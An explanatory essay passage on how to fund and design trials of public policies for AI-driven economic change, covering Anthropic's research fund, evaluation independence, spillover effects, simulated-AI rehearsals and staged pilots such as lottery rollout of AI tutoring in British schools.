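Anthropic's $200 million for economic research will go into an Economic Futures Research Fund, which will pay for large trials and evaluations of public policies. One such trial, the guaranteed-income experiment in Texas and Illinois, paid participants about $40 million, not counting research costs, so the fund could repeat it five times at most. It couldn't pay for ten years of the guaranteed income that a proper pilot community would need, even for a single town.

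An evaluation is independent only if its funder can't choose the outcome measure after seeing the results, control the data or block publication. Independence also depends on who chooses the questions. An AI company could pay for twenty honest trials of retraining and none of slowing automation, and readers would learn a lot about only one of the options. Governments and foundations therefore need to fund some of the research, even if companies offer to pay for all of it.

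### What no trial can test in advance

In most trials, a few people get a programme while everyone around them carries on as before. The effect may be different if the whole country gets it. A certificate in checking AI's work, for example, is worth less to a job applicant once everyone has one. Criminals might also change their methods once the whole public has learned the same warning signs.

Researchers can measure some of a programme's wider effects by training 10% of people in some towns and 90% in others, then tracking the untrained people as well. The French trial of job-search help used this approach. But researchers can't give AGI to one country and withhold it from an identical one, and the systems people would be responding to don't exist yet. Anthropic calls mass unemployment caused by AI "novel economic territory" and is less certain of its proposals for that scenario.

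Rehearsals can imitate some features of future AI. The researchers who tested children with the robot Robovie controlled it from out of sight. Similarly, a bank could have specialists secretly correct an AI's loan assessments until 99% were right, then see whether trained staff still caught the remaining errors. This would test the training against a more accurate AI than the bank can buy. It couldn't imitate an AI that knows more than any specialist, or show what happens when millions of people start using one in the same month.

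Staged pilots reduce the risk of spending heavily on a programme with a basic flaw. In *Test and Learn*, an annex to the British government's evaluation manual, Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues (2026) recommend starting small and first testing the assumptions that matter most and have the least evidence. For the lessons on checking AI, one such assumption might be that pupils will use the routine at home. A pilot in three schools could test this in a month, before the district recruits 146 classes. Voisey and colleagues acknowledge that this approach works best when signs of change appear quickly. If the intended outcome takes years, a pilot can test only the early steps towards it.

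Staff will keep improving the lessons during a pilot, so the district should settle on a final version before the full trial. Governments can also learn from a national rollout. Britain plans to make AI tutoring tools available to schools by the end of 2027, according to the government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*. If it can't supply every school at once, it could choose the first schools by lottery and compare their pupils' unaided work with that of pupils at schools still waiting.
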